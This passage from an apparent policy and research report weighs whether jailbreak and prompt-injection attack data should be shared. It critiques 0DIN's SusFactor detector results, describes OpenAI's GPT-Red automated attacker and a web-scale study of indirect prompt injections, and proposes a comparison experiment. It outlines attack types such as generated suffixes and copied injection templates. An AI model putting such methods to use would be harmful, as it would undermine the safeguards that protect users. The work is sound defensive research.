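| AUC on JailbreakBench | 0.954 | 0.733 |
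| AUC on WildGuardTest | 0.878 | 0.800 |

The increase from 12.1% to 77.5% overstates the difference between the two versions. Both used the same threshold, at which the second version flagged hardly anything, so it missed more attacks but also raised fewer false alarms. It would be fairer to set each version's threshold so that both flagged the same share of harmless prompts. AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, still fell substantially, so the purchased attacks helped.

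It is much less clear that the purchased attacks helped because they were private. Silverstein and colleagues stress that these attacks were only 5% of the training data, but they were 18% of the attacks, and each appeared about twice as often during training. The second version therefore had fewer attacks to learn from as well as different ones. Silverstein and colleagues did not train a version that replaced the purchased attacks with another 3,426 public ones.

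The types of attack the detector missed are a further reason for doubt. Without the purchased data, it missed between 85% and 96% of attacks that add a computer-generated suffix to a harmful request. It missed only 32% of attacks written by a language model in ordinary English, up from 12% with the purchased data. Researchers published the suffix methods years ago, and anyone can use them to generate examples. 0DIN's feed includes suffix attacks, but the public training data evidently contained few or none. A developer might have closed most of the gap for free by choosing better public data.

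The comparison with other detectors is also mixed. On JailbreakBench, SusFactor's AUC of 0.954 was too close to the 0.946 of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 to show a real difference. SusFactor did much better on WildGuardTest, with 0.878 against 0.657, but that test comes from the same source as much of SusFactor's public training data. The experiments with left-out datasets showed that familiar sources can inflate a score.

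Silverstein and colleagues searched for test prompts in the training data and found no overlap that affected their results. They acknowledge that they trained each version only once and that outsiders cannot repeat the work because the purchased attacks are private. 0DIN sells both the detector and the attacks, so it benefits if customers believe the attacks are essential.

0DIN says in its launch announcement that it retrains SusFactor continuously as new reports arrive. But Silverstein and colleagues describe monthly or quarterly retraining as a plan, and they tested only one snapshot of the feed. The benefit of fresh reports, the main thing subscribers pay for, is therefore still untested. 0DIN warns in its customer instructions that testing SusFactor on prompts from its training data would make it look better than it is. Customers who don't subscribe to the feed can't easily avoid those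 prompts, because they can't see the purchased attacks.

### Machine-made attacks as a substitute

A developer that could generate all the attacks it needed would have no reason to buy or exchange them. But the synthetic data Anthropic used to train its classifiers still depended on earlier discoveries, because the company generated some of it by giving a language model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques.

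OpenAI has since trained a model to find its own attacks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the attacking model trained against several defending models that were learning at the same time. The attacker earned a reward when it made a defender do something harmful, and the defender earned one for resisting and finishing the user's task. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped earning rewards and the attacker had to find new ones. OpenAI used roughly as much computing power for this training as it does for the reinforcement-learning stage of its main models.

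Wallace and colleagues then tested GPT-Red in scenarios from Gray Swan's Arena, with GPT-5.1 as the target. An ordinary model, GPT-5.5, matched the human participants with a single attack and did better when it could practise on the target first. GPT-Red did much better than both GPT-5.5 and the human participants.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked the finished model in the same scenarios, it succeeded less than 4% of the time. None of the human-written attacks from the Arena worked, although the grader wrongly counted one as a success. That is a strong result against old attacks, but people who attacked GPT-5.6 directly could adapt their attacks to it.

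In one test, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and kept the stronger half for evaluation. The model learned to resist more than half of the stronger attacks. This gives some support to Lakera's decision to publish weak attacks on agents while withholding the best ones, since weak attacks may still be useful for training. Lakera would have to release many more than 630 attacks to test this properly.

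*DARWIN* (2026) reports a similar method, in which a guardrail trains continuously on attacks from a model that keeps developing new ones. The guardrail caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe prompts across nine tests, more than any rival, but this figure doesn't measure false alarms. The rivals also differed in more than their training data, so the result doesn't show how much the machine-made attacks contributed.

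These experiments suggest that the largest developers lose less than they once did when others withhold attacks. A small developer can't afford a training run like GPT-Red's. It could use an existing model to write attacks, since GPT-5.5 matched the Arena's participants without special training, but a commercial model may refuse.

### What human attackers still add

Comparisons between human and machine attacks disagree, partly because they use very different human attacks. *AutoRed* (2025) found that prompts from human testers usually succeeded less than 10% of the time, while automated prompts did better. In *AutoRedTeamer* (2025), a jailbreak named after the hacker Pliny succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 48% for one of the attacks the system invented, though the invented attacks added to what the human ones could do. A few jailbreaks from experts may therefore be more useful than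 thousands of prompts from ordinary testers.

People are also more likely to think of a new kind of target. OpenAI's researchers set GPT-Red's goals and chose where it could insert text, and they caution that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it hasn't tried. GPT-Red also had less training on jailbreaks, long conversations and images than on other attacks. Human work may be particularly valuable in languages that models write badly. Sangfor's system failed on only one of its 15 threats, an attack in such a language, because the models could not generate good training data.

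A newly discovered attack may not stay exclusive for long. GPT-Red found a class of prompt injection new to OpenAI, and another research team found it independently at about the same time. If OpenAI had kept it secret, other defenders would have lost some time, but attackers might have found it anyway.

Defences that scored well on fixed sets of attacks have repeatedly failed against attackers who adapted to them. Developers can use a fixed set, whether public or private, to train a guardrail on known techniques and to check that an update hasn't undone an earlier fix, but they can't use it to find out how the guardrail will fare against someone who studies it.

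### How often attackers reuse published attacks

The case against publishing attacks depends on what attackers do with them, and there is little evidence about this. In January 2025, Google reported on how government-backed hackers had used its chatbot, Gemini. According to Fortune (2025), one group tried several publicly available jailbreak prompts. Computer Weekly reports that Google saw only a "handful" of such cases, and Google said the attempts failed. However, a well-known jailbreak is easier to detect than a new one, so Google may have missed attackers who wrote their own.

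Piet and colleagues found 54 jailbreaks in a collection of real chat logs, about 0.3% of the prompts. For most of their dataset, they had to use votes on a website that listed jailbreaks to estimate which ones people used. They assumed that half of attackers picked popular jailbreaks and half picked those gaining votes fastest. This model is reasonable, but it does not show how often anyone used a published jailbreak.

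The best evidence that people reuse attacks comes from prompt injections on websites. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two other sources for text aimed at AI systems. They confirmed 15,387 injections, 95% of which used one of 54 templates. One template appeared on 1,018 sites, so people were evidently copying each other or using the same tools.

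Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 known phrases and close variants, so they would have missed injections with original wording, and their result does not mean that 95% of attackers rely on published texts. Many of the people responsible for the injections were also not attackers in the usual sense. About 4,000 of the injections were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, and another 3,000 were meant to identify bots. About 1,500 were meant to improve or damage a reputation.

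The copied texts were also weak, as are most public injections of this kind. Khodayari and colleagues inserted 100 different injections into a summarising task for 13 models and ran 5,200 trials, and the models obeyed in 81 of them, or 1.6%. Small models that received plain text obeyed most often, at 8%. In some of the other trials, the injection failed only because the page was too long for the model, so the average makes the models look slightly safer than they are.

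### How long they work, and whether publication speeds fixes

Injections can stay online for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the pages on which they had found injections in October 2025. Of the copies from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection. But their sample excludes pages whose owners had removed an injection before October 2025, so a typical injection probably disappears sooner than this figure suggests.

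An attack can remain online long after it has stopped working. The AgentDojo message that Reflection tested after two years still worked often on three of 11 models, but it is only one attack. Whether an attack works also depends on the model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that only 4.7% of 3,212 jailbreak prompts worked reliably on every model it tested. Nobody appears to have tested a large set of published jailbreaks on successive versions of the main commercial models and recorded when each one stopped working.

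Nobody appears to have measured whether publication makes developers fix jailbreaks sooner. 0DIN has dated reports and test results for each model, so it could calculate how long developers take to fix a flaw after a private report. It couldn't use these records to measure the effect of publication, because it publishes a model flaw only after the flaw has mostly stopped working.

A disclosure body could test whether a publication deadline makes developers fix jailbreaks sooner, using low-risk ones such as those that only produce rude language. It would report a batch to the developers and tell them which half, chosen at random, would become public after 90 days. If developers fixed that half sooner, the deadline would be the likely reason. The body could then count how often people used the published jailbreaks, if the developers agreed to search their logs.

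### An experiment that would settle more

No experiment has yet compared equal defenders with different access to attack data. One could start with several copies of the same small guardrail and train them on:

- public attacks only
- public attacks and one vendor's private collection
- public attacks and a pool from several vendors
- public attacks and machine-made ones

Every copy should receive the same number of attacks and the same harmless prompts. That would avoid the main fault in 0DIN's comparison, where one version had more attacks to learn from. A second round could use each collection in full, so that the results reflect any advantage from size. The organisers should train each copy several times, because a single run may do well by chance. They should also set every threshold to give the same rate of false alarms.

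All the test attacks should be newer than the training data. Some should be used on every guardrail and come from sources that supplied none of the training data. For the rest, skilled people should spend equal time trying to get past each guardrail. If one guardrail misses 10% of attacks and another 15%, the organisers would need about 700 distinct attacks on each to detect the difference reliably. They would need far more raw attempts than that, because near copies would not count.

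Repeating the test after three, six and twelve months would also show how long a private collection remains useful. If its advantage disappeared within six months, vendors could publish older data and lose little. If the shared pool did much better than any single collection, withholding data would clearly be weakening defences. If machine-made attacks worked as well as the pool, the argument for sharing would be much weaker, at least for companies that can afford to generate them.

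The UK AI Security Institute would be a natural organiser, since it already holds all of Gray Swan's Arena data and has worked with Lakera on b3. Vendors could give it their collections in confidence, and it could publish the scores without releasing any attacks. Training should be affordable, because a guardrail as small as SusFactor can run on an ordinary laptop. Persuading vendors to take part would be harder, since the results might show that their private data is worth less than they tell customers.
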